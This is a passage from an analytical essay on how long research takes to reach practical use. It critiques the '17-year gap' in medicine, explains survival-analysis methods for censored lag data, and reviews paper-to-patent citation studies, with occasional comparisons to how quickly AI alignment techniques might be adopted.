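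Not every treatment goes through these stages in order. Screening programmes and talking therapies don't need a drug licence, and doctors sometimes adopt a treatment before there is evidence that it works. For 25 years, they widely used the drug lidocaine as a preventive treatment after heart attacks without such evidence.

### What Balas and Boren added together

Balas and Boren's 2000 review, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, is the paper that followed research through to implementation, and it is also the usual source of the 17-year figure. For each of nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta blockers after a heart attack, they found a landmark trial and a recent rate of use. They divided each rate by the years since the trial and averaged the results, which gave an increase of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that speed, a procedure that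 nobody used when the trial appeared would reach 50% use after 15.6 years.

Earlier studies suggested that evidence needs at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks. Balas and Boren subtracted this from 15.6 years and described the remaining 9.3, which nobody observed directly, as the time needed to put the evidence into practice. Adding roughly a year between submission and publication brings the total to about 17.

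The 6.3-year figure was a minimum. One of the studies behind it found that experts took between 6 and 13 years to recommend a treatment after the trials. Morris and colleagues calculate that using this whole range changes the estimate of the total lag from 17 years to a range of 17 to 23 years.

The average rate of 3.2 percentage points a year also combines procedures that spread at very different speeds. Going by the dates of the sources that Balas and Boren cite, use of cholesterol screening grew by almost 6 points a year, a rate that would reach 50% in about 8 years. Use of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks grew by about 1 point a year and would take about 45 years. Averaging the nine procedures' times to reach 50%, instead of their rates, gives about 20 years, not 15.6.

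The choice of threshold affects the estimate just as much. If use grows by 3.2 percentage points a year, a procedure reaches 20% use in about 6 years and 80% in 25, and Balas and Boren asked whether 50% was enough to count as a success. The calculation also assumes that use starts from zero and rises at a constant rate. But the flu trial they chose, from 1968, compared live and killed vaccines, so flu vaccination was clearly older than the trial.

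The 17 years start when researchers submit a finished trial for publication, so they exclude laboratory research and the time spent testing the treatment on patients.

### Other studies that arrived at 17

Another 17-year estimate can be traced to a response to Project Hindsight, whose findings encouraged American politicians to favour applied research in medicine too. Julius Comroe, a respiratory physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, responded in 1976 with a study of the top ten clinical advances in heart and lung medicine. They reported that 41% of the articles essential to these advances described research that had no clinical aim at the time, and that 62% came from basic research. The 306-year lag for the ECG also comes from this study.

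Greek and Greek (2010), in *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, review criticisms of Comroe and Dripps's study. In 1987 Richard Smith of the *British Medical Journal* noted that it omitted the discovery that smoking damages the heart and lungs, which had probably done more for patients than any of the advances on the list. Another critic complained that Comroe and Dripps hadn't made clear whose opinions they had surveyed or what counted as a key article. When Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the work using citations, they judged the original "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". In their own version, only 2 to 21% of the research was basic.

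Greek and Greek oppose animal experiments, so they have a reason to emphasize this failure, but Grant's own conclusion is clear enough without their account. The lower percentage is weaker evidence, because Grant's team studied the care of newborn babies, where basic research may have mattered less than in heart surgery. As with Hindsight and TRACES, the choice of cases could explain much of the difference.

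Grant's team also estimated a lag, by tracing the papers behind five advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations. The citations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for each of the other three. These figures depend on the number of generations traced, and stopping at three would have given a shorter lag.

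A third 17-year figure comes from Katharina Wratschko's 2009 book on the pharmaceutical industry, which gives a range of 10 to 17 years from a drug's discovery to its sale.

British economists have also used 17 years as the time between funding research on cardiovascular disease and seeing a health benefit. Their later studies show how they calculate such figures. *Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* found that the 3,237 papers cited in 22 clinical guidelines were 9 years old on average. The economists added an estimated 3 years between funding and publication and 4 years between recommendation and better health, for a total of 16. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* adds the same 7 years to an average age of 8, for a total of 15. Almost half of each total is therefore an assumption carried over from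 one disease to another. The age of a cited paper also isn't an exact measure of the delay before use, since a new guideline may cite an old paper that doctors have relied on for years.

Morris and colleagues wondered whether it was a coincidence that studies of so many different lags reached the same average. They suggested that citation indexes, records and memories don't go back far enough to capture the longest lags, which would limit how high all the averages could be. If they are right, the studies agree partly because their sources share this limit, and we shouldn't treat the agreement as independent confirmation.

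### Timing whole treatments

Researchers who follow a single treatment from its origin usually find longer lags. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney and colleagues (2015) developed a consistent method for tracing treatments this way. They chose 11 "calibration points" that normally have a clear date, such as the first patient recruited, the main publication, the regulator's approval and the first guideline. They arranged each treatment's history in parallel tracks because the stages often overlap.

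They count each stage only until the next one begins, so that overlapping years aren't counted twice. For example, a study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery) started in 1984 and reported in 1991, but a large randomised trial was already under way in 1989, so the stage counts as 5 years rather than 7.

They applied the method to seven case studies, measuring from when somebody first defined a clear intervention to test until a national effort to introduce it began in the UK. The table combines some of their stages and omits an earlier end point for smoking, the ban on television advertising, which came after 26 years.

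| Intervention | Years from discovery to human research | To first research review | To first policy statement | To implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (blood pressure drug) | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine (antipsychotic drug) | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for aortic aneurysms | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Evidence on passive smoking, to widespread smoking bans | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
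| Evidence that smoking is harmful, to a widespread advertising ban | 12 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 54 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Early intervention for schizophrenia | 6 | none before policy | 7 | 5 | 18 |

Some of these dates are estimates, and seven case studies can't establish a typical lag, but the differences between the rows are still informative. Drug companies had a strong commercial reason to hurry, and both drugs reached human trials within four years. No company was promoting the evidence about smoking, and the widespread advertising ban came 36 years after reviewers had summarised the evidence of harm. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, couldn't be widely used until the health service had trained enough therapists. An alignment technique that also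 makes a product more useful might therefore move towards use quickly, as the drugs did, while one that only restricts the product might move slowly, as the evidence on smoking did.

A lag can also be longer because the relevant institution does not exist yet. The national body that writes clinical guidelines for England recommended olanzapine in 2002, but it had only recently begun to publish guidelines, so part of the delay was due to the age of the institution rather than to the drug.

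Other studies of whole treatments found similar or longer lags. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson studied the histories of individual drugs and found that the time from the enabling scientific research to the market ranged from 11 to 67 years, with a mean of 28. In 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found a similar median of 24 years from the first description of a treatment to a paper with more than 1,000 citations. The interquartile range was 14 to 44 years, so a quarter of the treatments took longer than 44 years.

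That study's end point is a famous paper, which may come well before or well after doctors adopt the treatment. The study also can't estimate p, because the team started from treatments that had become prominent.

Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, used a much easier end point, a study of humans alone. He followed citations through 20 million papers and counted the years until a chain of citations connected each paper to such a study. Among the papers that reached one, those on cells and molecules took 8.7 years on average and those on animals took 10.4. Weber notes that these are lower limits, since a study in humans may not change anybody's treatment. Only 10% of citations directly linked distant kinds of research, such as a purely human study and one on cells, so most findings seem to reach the clinic through a series of intermediate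 papers.

### Newer evidence

Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, asked their colleagues to stop quoting the figure. They examined 135 recent articles that cited Balas and Boren and found that 77 repeated the 17-year figure, while another 28 cited the paper to support a general complaint that adoption is slow. They argued that the original analysis is more nuanced than these citations suggest, that evidence from before 2000 can't describe a world with social media and professional "knowledge brokers", and that nobody has established how fast adoption ought to be. Adoption can be too fast, as when some doctors took up ivermectin, an unproven treatment, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

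These are good reasons to distrust the number, but they don't show whether the true lag is now shorter. Even this critique wrongly describes the 17 years as an average over several studies. Balas and Boren got it by adding up the time taken by each stage.

In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) used software to compare German cancer guidelines with databases of trials. They found 22 treatments that the guidelines had newly recommended between 2022 and 2024. The recommendations came an average of 9.05 years after the first human trial, and the slowest took 20.8 years. The wait between publication and recommendation averaged 1.7 years when the evidence came from a phase III trial and 3 years when it came from an earlier phase. In one case the wait was almost 12 years, and in a few others the guideline panel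 recommended the treatment before the results were published.

The German figure of 9 years and Balas and Boren's 17 cover different periods, so they don't show that the lag has fallen. The German figure starts earlier, at the first human trial, and stops earlier, at the guideline. The fairest comparison is for the step from publication to recommendation, where 1.7 to 3 years is much less than the minimum of 6 that Balas and Boren used. This difference could be real progress, but cancer guidelines may always have been quicker than others, and the German data include only treatments that succeeded.

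Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues (2026) plan to retest the 17-year figure directly. They published their protocol, *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, in April 2026, and it contains no results. They intend to take 159 articles on trials of drugs for anaemia in kidney patients and measure the time from each result's first public release to the first systematic recommendation that used it. All 159 are already known to have reached a guideline, so the study can estimate the conditional lag for these drugs, but not p. It also ends at the guideline, so it won't measure the slow spread among doctors that makes up more than half of the original 17 years.

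### Testing time and waiting time

*How long does biomedical research take?* recommends the term "time elapsed" for the whole period between discovery and use, and keeps "time lag" for delays that serve no purpose. Much of the elapsed time is useful. Screening for aneurysms, for example, can expose patients to a serious operation to repair an aneurysm that would never have burst, so health officials needed a large, slow trial to find out whether screening did more good than harm.

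Some of the data separate testing time from waiting time. In a study of American drugs from the 1980s and 1990s, which Morris and colleagues include in their table, companies spent about 6 years on clinical testing before they applied for approval, and the regulator took another year and a half to decide. For AIDS trials registered between 1986 and 1996, the median trial took 2.6 years to complete. Researchers then took 1.4 years to submit the results to a journal, and the journal took 0.8 years to publish them. Those two waits made up nearly half of the total time and produced no new evidence about the drug.

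COVID-19 vaccines show how far people can shorten both kinds of time. In June 2020, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* whether a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. They identified four ways to save time: spending more, running stages in parallel, starting a stage before the previous one has proved successful, and improving procedures such as ethical review. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine that December, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

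But those 11 months leave out a lot of earlier work. Several teams were already developing vaccines against MERS, a related virus, and one at Oxford had been planning how to respond to an unknown "Disease X". Lockdowns had also closed many other laboratories, so the vaccine projects faced less competition for resources than usual. A crisis can greatly shorten the final stages when the basic research is ready, but there is much less reason to think it could do the same for research nobody has started.

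Only some of this time has a counterpart in alignment. A cancer drug trial has to wait for patients to enrol and for their disease to progress, whereas researchers can often test a training method on an AI model within weeks. Without trials and regulatory approval, the German cancer figure would be perhaps 6 or 7 years shorter. The 17-year figure would not change, because it covers only publishing, reviewing and changing what doctors do. Alignment researchers face versions of all three, but a handful of frontier developers can change their methods far more easily than a whole medical profession can. A finished alignment technique would therefore probably take less than 17 years to be used for the first time.

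New statistical methods may be a closer comparison, because medical researchers can adopt them without a trial or a licence. Douglas Altman and Steven Goodman found that a paper introducing a new technique took 4 to 6 years to collect 25 citations in medical journals. An article explaining a technique to non-specialists could collect 500 in the same period.

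## Correcting for failures and unfinished cases

Project Hindsight, TRACES and most studies of medical lags started from something already in use and traced it back to the research behind it. They left out research that never led anywhere, which causes survivorship bias. For example, the 24-year median that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues reported in 2008 would have been the same even if 99% of other treatments had come to nothing.

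The alternative is to choose a batch of research at the start and follow it forwards. But the follow-up has to end at some point, and a result that is still unused by then may be used later. Statisticians call such cases censored. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues point out in *Survival Analysis Part I* (2003) that the time observed in a censored case is shorter than the true time, so it can't simply be averaged with the others.

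### Errors in both directions

Suppose researchers publish ten results in the same year. Five eventually reach use, after 3, 5, 8, 15 and 25 years, and the other five never do. The true p is 50%, and the median lag among the successes is 8 years. After ten years, only the first three have reached use. Someone who ignores the other seven results at that point would estimate p at 100% and the median lag at 5 years. Counting all seven as failures would lower the estimate of p to 30%, which is too low, and leave the median at 5 years.

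Survivorship bias makes research look more likely to reach use than it is, while counting unfinished cases as failures makes it look less likely. Both errors make the lag look too short, because they leave out the slow successes.

The missing slow cases matter most when many of the starting events are recent. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of estimating the time from first symptoms to death using only people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone who fell ill on 31 March would be in that sample only if they died within about five days. Estimates of the disease's incubation period had the same problem. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a team whose average estimate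 rose from 3.5 to 4.7 days after correcting for it. The corrected figure supported a quarantine of 14 days instead of 10.

This mistake is easy to make in alignment because the field is young. If someone in 2026 averaged the lags of techniques proposed since 2018 and already in use by developers, the result would be under nine years, no matter how long most techniques eventually take. Collecting more completed cases wouldn't help. Seaman and colleagues show that an analyst can't estimate from such cases how many others will take longer than the observation period without assuming a particular mathematical shape for the distribution of lags.

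Tracing today's products back to the research behind them can make lags look too long, because an old discovery may be counted again, with a longer lag, each time a new product uses it.

Growth in the volume of research has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all discoveries take 5 years to reach use and half take 25, and the number of discoveries doubles every 20 years. This year's slow successes were discovered 20 years before its fast ones, when scientists were making half as many discoveries, so they account for only a third of this year's successes. Charniga and colleagues describe this bias in growing epidemics and note that it reverses when cases are falling. A backward-looking study could therefore be wrong in either direction, depending on how far back it goes and how fast the field was growing.

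### Following promising research forwards

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) avoided survivorship bias by selecting research for its early promise, whether or not it later succeeded. They searched six leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, for papers from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

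By then 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial, and 19 of those had produced at least one favourable trial. Five had a licence for clinical use, and doctors were using only one of them widely. The estimate of p after about 20 years is 27%, 5% or 1%, depending on whether the end point is a randomised trial, a licence or wide use. The 5% is uncertain because there were so few successes, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

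Some of the other technologies could have succeeded after 2002, but probably not many. The team found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. The 22 that had reached a randomised trial but had no licence are harder to predict.

Weber cites this study alongside the 2008 median of 24 years, but the two figures describe different sets of successes, so they shouldn't be combined by taking about a quarter as p and 24 years as the median lag. The quarter refers to technologies that reached a randomised trial, while the 24 years is measured up to a highly cited paper.

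Industry involvement was the strongest predictor of human testing. When one of a paper's authors worked for a company, testing went about eight times as fast (confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises*, suggested that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the beginning. Companies may also have chosen to work on the most promising ideas, in which case the quality of those ideas explains part of the difference in speed. The same doubt would apply to any comparison of alignment research done inside and outside AI companies.

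A low p doesn't show that the unused research was bad. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments later tested in humans had worked about as well in animals as the rest.

### From animal studies to approved treatments

A larger study, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), started one step later, following 367 therapies for 54 diseases from the first published animal study. Of the therapies, 165 had reached a human study, 132 a randomised trial and 14 regulatory approval.

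Some of the 367 therapies were too new to have had much chance of progressing. Among the 281 whose first animal study was more than ten years old, 50% had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. The share approved ranged from none of the 16 therapies for mental health disorders to 20% of the 15 for cancer. It was 1% among the 166 for the heart and circulation (including stroke).

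Ineichen and colleagues couldn't estimate a median lag for all the therapies. The median is the time by which half of them have won approval, so it doesn't exist if only 5% ever do. Among the approved therapies, the median lag was 10 years and the longest was 34. In 49 cases the first animal study came after the first clinical trial, so the lag between them was negative, as it was for thermodynamics and the steam engine.

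The 5% may be too high for animal research in general. Ineichen and colleagues found the therapies through reviews of how well animal results carry over to people, and they warn that such reviews may be more common in fields where a therapy has already worked.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies, published between 1990 and 2010, that tested treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats and other small animals. About 20% of the studies led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify, three (3.6%) won approval as the first drug of their kind for the injury studied in animals.

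Entwistle and colleagues call 3.6% the true regulatory success rate for new therapies in this field. But all 83 drugs had already produced clinical data, so the figure leaves out every drug that developers dropped earlier. The rate for all animal-tested ideas is probably lower. In *Six decades of evidence*, Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same gap in their data, in which 80 to 91% of drugs failed during clinical development. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments. The resulting success rate of 9 to 20% is well above Ineichen's 5%, partly because the count starts at human trials.

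The definition of success matters even more. Another 29 of the 83 drugs had approval for a different condition from the one in the animal studies. If any approval counts, including regional ones, the success rate rises from 3.6% to 49%. Project Hindsight faced a similar problem with the Navaho missile, which failed as a weapon but supplied technology to others. Anyone estimating p for alignment would have to decide whether to count a technique that developers adopt only because it makes a product more useful.

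Approval also doesn't guarantee a benefit. One of the three successful drugs was human growth hormone, which scientists had tested in animals as a treatment for burns. In a later trial of 532 intensive care patients, 44% of those who received it died, compared with 18% of the others.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses unfinished cases without guessing how they will end. Each case counts for as long as somebody is following it and then drops out of the calculation. Whenever a result reaches use, the analyst updates the estimated share still unused:

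**new share unused = old share unused × (1 − d/n)**

Here n is the number of results that were unused and still under observation just before that moment, and d is the number that reached use at that moment. The table applies this calculation to six hypothetical research results. Their follow-up times differ because they appeared in different years but the study ended on the same date for all of them.

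| Result | What happened | Still under observation just before (n) | Multiply by | Estimated share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reached use after 2 years | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| B | Unused when the study ended, after 3 years | 5 | no change | 83% |
| C | Reached use after 4 years | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| D | Reached use after 6 years | 3 | 2/3 | 42% |
| E | Unused when the study ended, after 7 years | 2 | no change | 42% |
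| F | Unused when the study ended, after 10 years | 1 | no change | 42% |

The method counts result B as unused at year 2 but leaves it out at year 4, because nobody knows what happened to it after year 3. An estimated 58% of results reach use within ten years, whereas counting B, E and F as failures would give only 50%. The share still unused first falls below half at year 6, so the estimated median lag is 6 years, compared with 4 for the three completed cases alone.

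The right-hand end of such a curve is usually its least reliable part. After year 7 in this example, the estimate depends on result F alone. If F had reached use in year 9, the share still unused would have fallen from 42% to zero.

The method also assumes that a censored case has the same prospects as the cases that remain under observation. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who break this assumption by leaving a trial because a drug is making them ill. Alignment data could break it too. If AI companies stopped describing their training methods just as they began to use a valuable technique, an outside researcher would miss the technique's success, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share in use would be too low.

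### Cure models

The Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't show whether the results still unused at the end are slow or will never reach use. A cure model is meant to separate the two groups. Cancer researchers use such models when some patients, whom they call cured, will never relapse. For research lags, the event is use instead of relapse, so the "cured" cases are the results that nobody will ever use.

Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, set out the standard form. In terms of research lags it is:

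**share still unused after t years = (1 − p) + p × (1 − G(t))**

The first term is the share of results that never reach use, and the second is the share that will but haven't yet. Subtracting both from one leaves p × G(t), the chance of use before a deadline. To fit the model, a statistician chooses a family of curves for G, then finds the value of p and the curve in that family that best match the data.

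Most of the information about p comes from a plateau, a long stretch at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve in which many cases are still under observation and almost none has the event. In a leukaemia trial that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues use as an example, the curve had a clear plateau with more than seven years of follow-up. When they kept only the first year of data, the curve was still falling at the end.

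An estimate of p is reliable only if the follow-up lasts longer than the slowest success takes. Suppose 5% of results have reached use after ten years. It could be that p is 5% and every success has already arrived, or that p is 50% and only a tenth of the successes have arrived. Both give the same p × G(10), so ten years of data may not be enough to distinguish them. After 40 years, though, the share in use could be 5% in the first case and close to 50% in the second.

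A plateau can also be false. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated cases in which the event always happens eventually but comes in waves. When they stopped the follow-up between the first two waves, a cure model estimated that about 55% of cases would never have the event. When they stopped it after the second wave, the estimate was 25%. The true figure was zero, but the standard statistical tests supported both plateaus.

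Research can also come into use in waves. Someone who followed research on synthetic rubber until 1938, just before the Second World War made it important, could easily have concluded that it would never matter much.

Putter and Andersen mainly object that cure models often ignore competing risks, which are events that prevent the one being studied. For example, a leukaemia patient who dies in remission can't relapse later. Treating that death as ordinary censoring gives the relapse rate in an imaginary world where nobody dies before relapsing. Putter and Andersen therefore recommend estimating the chance of each outcome separately. In alignment research, a better method could replace a technique before anyone uses it. A study should record this as a separate outcome, not as an unfinished case.

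### The chance of approval within ten years

Ineichen's figures show how much these corrections can matter. Someone who reads that the median lag from animal study to approval is ten years might conclude that a therapy entering animal tests today has a 50% chance of approval within ten years. But the median describes only the therapies that won approval. Taking p as 5% and G(10) as 0.5 gives:

**0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%**

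That is one therapy in 40, and the careless reading is too high by a factor of 20.

The 2.5% is approximate. The 5% comes from the 281 older therapies, while the median comes from all the approved ones. There were only 14 approvals, and Ineichen and colleagues could not estimate an upper limit for the median's confidence interval, which starts at 4 years. The therapies may also come from unusually successful fields, which would make the figure too high.

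Future approvals need not change the estimated chance of reaching use by a given deadline. Suppose another 14 of the 281 therapies eventually win approval, each more than ten years after its first animal study. Then p would double to 10% and G(10) would halve to 0.25, so the chance of approval within ten years would still be 2.5%. If researchers have followed every case for at least T years, p × G(T) is the share that reached use in that time, and they don't need to know p and G separately. They need a cure model, or some other way of extrapolating, only for deadlines longer than the follow-up.

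This is useful for alignment, where many people worry about deadlines of five or ten years. In a field with decades of records, a historian could take a batch of results from the 1990s and count how many reached use within five years, without having to decide whether the rest ever would.

### A checklist for reading a lag estimate

Charniga and colleagues give epidemiologists a checklist for estimating and reporting delays. For research lags, these are the questions to ask:

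1. What events start and end the count, and how much would the figure change with a stricter definition of use?
2. Did the researchers choose their cases before they knew which had succeeded? If they started from successes, the study can't provide p.
3. How long did they follow the newest cases? Slow successes among those cases will be missing.
4. Did they drop the unfinished cases, count them as failures or treat them as censored?
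5. Does the median describe all the research or only the part that reached use?
6. How many successes is the estimate based on?
7. Can you find the share of all results that reached use within your own deadline? If so, use that instead of the median.

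## Lags measured by patents that cite papers

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues investigated what became of 101 promising papers. Patents let researchers do something similar by computer for millions of papers. A patent gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from making or selling an invention. Because the invention has to be new, the application lists earlier work, usually older patents and sometimes scientific papers, and the patent office's examiner may add more. Each reference to a paper gives a lag, measured from the paper's publication to the patent's filing, publication or grant. The grant can come more than two years after filing.

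### Counting the steps from paper to patent

Many papers are linked to a patent only through other papers that cite them. *The dual frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) measures these indirect links by citation distance, the smallest number of citation steps between a paper and a patent.

Suppose a company files a patent in 2026 on a way of training AI models. The patent cites a 2020 paper that tested the method. That paper cites a 2012 paper that describes an algorithm, and the 2012 paper cites a theorem from 1998.

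| Paper | Year | Citation distance | Lag to the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the method | 2020 | 1 | 6 years |
| Algorithm | 2012 | 2 | 14 years |
| Theorem | 1998 | 3 | 28 years |

If the patent also cited the algorithm paper directly, that paper's distance would fall to 1 and the theorem paper's to 2, but their lags would still be 14 and 28 years.

To calculate these distances for a whole network, a computer assigns distance 1 to every paper that a patent cites. It assigns distance 2 to the papers that those papers cite, unless they already have a number, and continues until it finds no new papers. Patents get a distance from science in the same way, so a patent that cites no papers but cites a patent that does has distance 2.

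### The results for all fields

Ahmadpoor and Jones applied this method to 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% linked forward to a patent, and 61% of patents linked back to a paper. Jones told Kellogg Insight that he would not have expected the first figure to be so high.

The 80% figure is a poor estimate of p, the share of results that ever reach use, because it leaves out papers that nobody cited and counts citation chains of any length. If every paper cites 30 others, a patent that cites a single paper could be connected to 30 papers at two steps, 900 at three and 27,000 at four, and the inventor can't have needed all of them. Direct citations are much rarer. Patents directly cited only 1.41 million of the 32 million papers, or 4.4% (Ke, 2018, *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*).

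The mean lag was 6.66 years for papers that a patent cited directly and about 20 years for papers six citation steps away, so each extra step added about 2.7 years on average. The last step, from paper to patent, was the slowest. This fits Ke's finding in biomedicine that scientists pick up papers much sooner than inventors do.

Papers and patents directly linked by a citation also tended to have more influence in their own domains than those with more distant links. This supports Stokes's view that research can be both useful and fundamental.

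Fields differed greatly in their distance from patents. Mathematics was the most distant, with a mean of 4.97 steps. Computer science was among the closest. Patents directly cited 42% of the computer science papers that had any connection to a patent, though the share of all computer science papers would be lower. If every step adds the same 2.7 years, 4.97 steps correspond to a lag of about 17 years. This is only a rough guide to mathematics because the lags come from all fields together, and its resemblance to the medical figure is a coincidence.

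Alignment research includes work at both ends of this range. A proof about an idealised debate is close to mathematics and would probably influence a product through several later papers. A training method already tested on a language model could be one step away from a product.

### Why other estimates differ

Several other studies have measured the time between papers and patents. In *Assessing the Influence of ERC-funded Research on Patented Inventions*, Munari, Righi and colleagues (2022) traced 172,683 papers from projects funded by the European Research Council (ERC), which supports basic research. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* compares clean energy patents with those for fossil fuels and other "dirty" technologies. In *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured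 lags for about 52,000 inventions whose patents cited at least five papers. In a preliminary draft, *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Arts and Melluso examined all 7.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and mid-2023.

| Source | What it timed | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Paper to a patent that cites it directly | Mean 6.66 |
| Munari and colleagues | Paper to patent filing | Mean 3.69 |
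| Ke | Peak in citations from papers to peak in citations from patents | Median 6 |
| *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* | Paper to clean energy patent | Mean about 5 in the 1980s, later about 8 |
| Rose and colleagues | Paper to publication of the patent | Median 8 |
| Arts and Melluso | Paper to patent filing | Mean 10, median 9 |

The ERC figure is the lowest mainly because the research was so recent. The earliest projects started in 2008 and the patent data end in 2021, so no lag could be longer than about 13 years, and most of the papers had far less time to be cited. Patents had cited work from 58% of the projects that started in 2008 but only 26% of those that started in 2016. Elsewhere in the report, Munari and colleagues give the average as 3.07 years, apparently for the same interval.

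*Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023), a Science|Business news item about the report, applies the average to basic research in general, but patents had cited only 7.45% of the papers.

Ke's six years is the time between two peaks, and covers only the 79% of papers for which the patent peak came later. Measured from publication, the median paper reached its peak in patent citations after 8 years. Ke also dates patents by the year they were granted, which adds the time the patent office spent examining them.

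If we treat a patent citation as use, Ke's data give a rough estimate of p × G(5), the chance that a paper is used within five years. Patents had cited 4% of biomedical papers, and about 30% of those received their first patent citation within five years, so the estimate is 1.2%, or about one paper in 80. The share cited also varied by field. Patents had cited 14% of papers in biotechnology journals but under 2% of those in general medicine.

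The average age of the papers that clean energy patents cite rose from about five years to about eight. This could mean that findings now take longer to reach inventors, or that inventors find new papers as quickly as before but also cite more old ones. The average alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and only the first should worry someone publishing a result today.

Other researchers link papers and patents through shared phrases instead of citations. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), the median time from a paper to the grant of a linked patent was 12.3 years when the two shared one scientific phrase and 7.9 years when they shared four or more. Arts and Melluso traced each phrase in a patent back to the first paper that used it and found an average age of 46 years. Many of these phrases, such as "amino acid sequence", are now ordinary technical vocabulary.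 Isenson's teams avoided a similar problem in Project Hindsight by not counting every use of Newton's laws. The shorter lags from stricter links are probably the better guide to how soon someone might use a new result.

### How well citations track influence

Patent applicants cite papers for legal reasons as well as scientific ones. In the United States and Israel, they must disclose all the relevant earlier work they know about, and a court can refuse to enforce the patent if they don't. This encourages them to cite anything that might matter. Some citations may be courtesies to colleagues, and an examiner can add papers that the inventor never read.

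Rose and colleagues tested how closely patents relate to the papers they cite, using a language model that ranks papers by their similarity to a patent. Across 15.9 million citations, only 13% of the cited papers were among the 1,000 most similar to the patent. Papers cited by American patents were seven percentage points less likely to be in that group than papers cited by European ones, after adjusting for technology and year. A dissimilar paper can still matter, since an invention can depend on a statistical method from an unrelated field. But Arts and Melluso review surveys of inventors, which found that roughly 50 to 70% of the papers in patents' reference lists were not important to the invention. *Discoverability matters* (2026), a study of open-access publishing, argues that citation counts can't show whether an inventor used a paper in any depth or merely listed it.

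Patents also leave out papers that mattered. Among patents whose inventors reported in the surveys that they relied on research, 30 to 65% cited no papers. Arts and Melluso assembled cases in which an inventor almost certainly knew the paper behind an idea, for example because the inventor had written it. In these cases, the patent cited the paper only 26 to 56% of the time. Inventors were more likely to omit older papers, which would make lags based on citations too short.

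Some of the fastest transfers are missing as well. Publishing a discovery can stop its discoverer from patenting it, so researchers have a reason to file the patent first. ERC grant holders reported 1,550 patent applications from their own projects, and only 22% cited an earlier paper from the same project. Many of the other inventions may have come before the paper, or at almost the same time. Omitting them would make the measured lags too long, but we can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

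Knowledge also flows from patents to papers. Of the scientific phrases that Arts and Melluso found in both, 43% appeared in a patent first. One was "interleukin-7", an immune-system protein that a company described in a 1988 patent application and almost a thousand papers later mentioned. Citations are a poor way to study this flow, because papers rarely cite patents. Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, searched 189,073 articles about AI in a medical archive and found only 746 with a tagged reference to a patent.

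Even a patent that depends on a paper may never become a product. The European Research Council's *Use of patents* (2025) surveyed grant holders who had applied for patents on their research. They had used their inventions commercially in about 44% of cases, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New ERC report illustrates how ERC grantees commercialise their patented inventions* (2025). A citation in a patent therefore comes earlier than a sale and is easier to achieve.

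### Patents and code in responsible AI

The closest of these studies to alignment is *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, by Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024). They identified 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on responsible AI, which covers fairness, privacy, accountability, explainability and sustainability. For each paper, they looked for patents that cited it and public code on GitHub connected with it.

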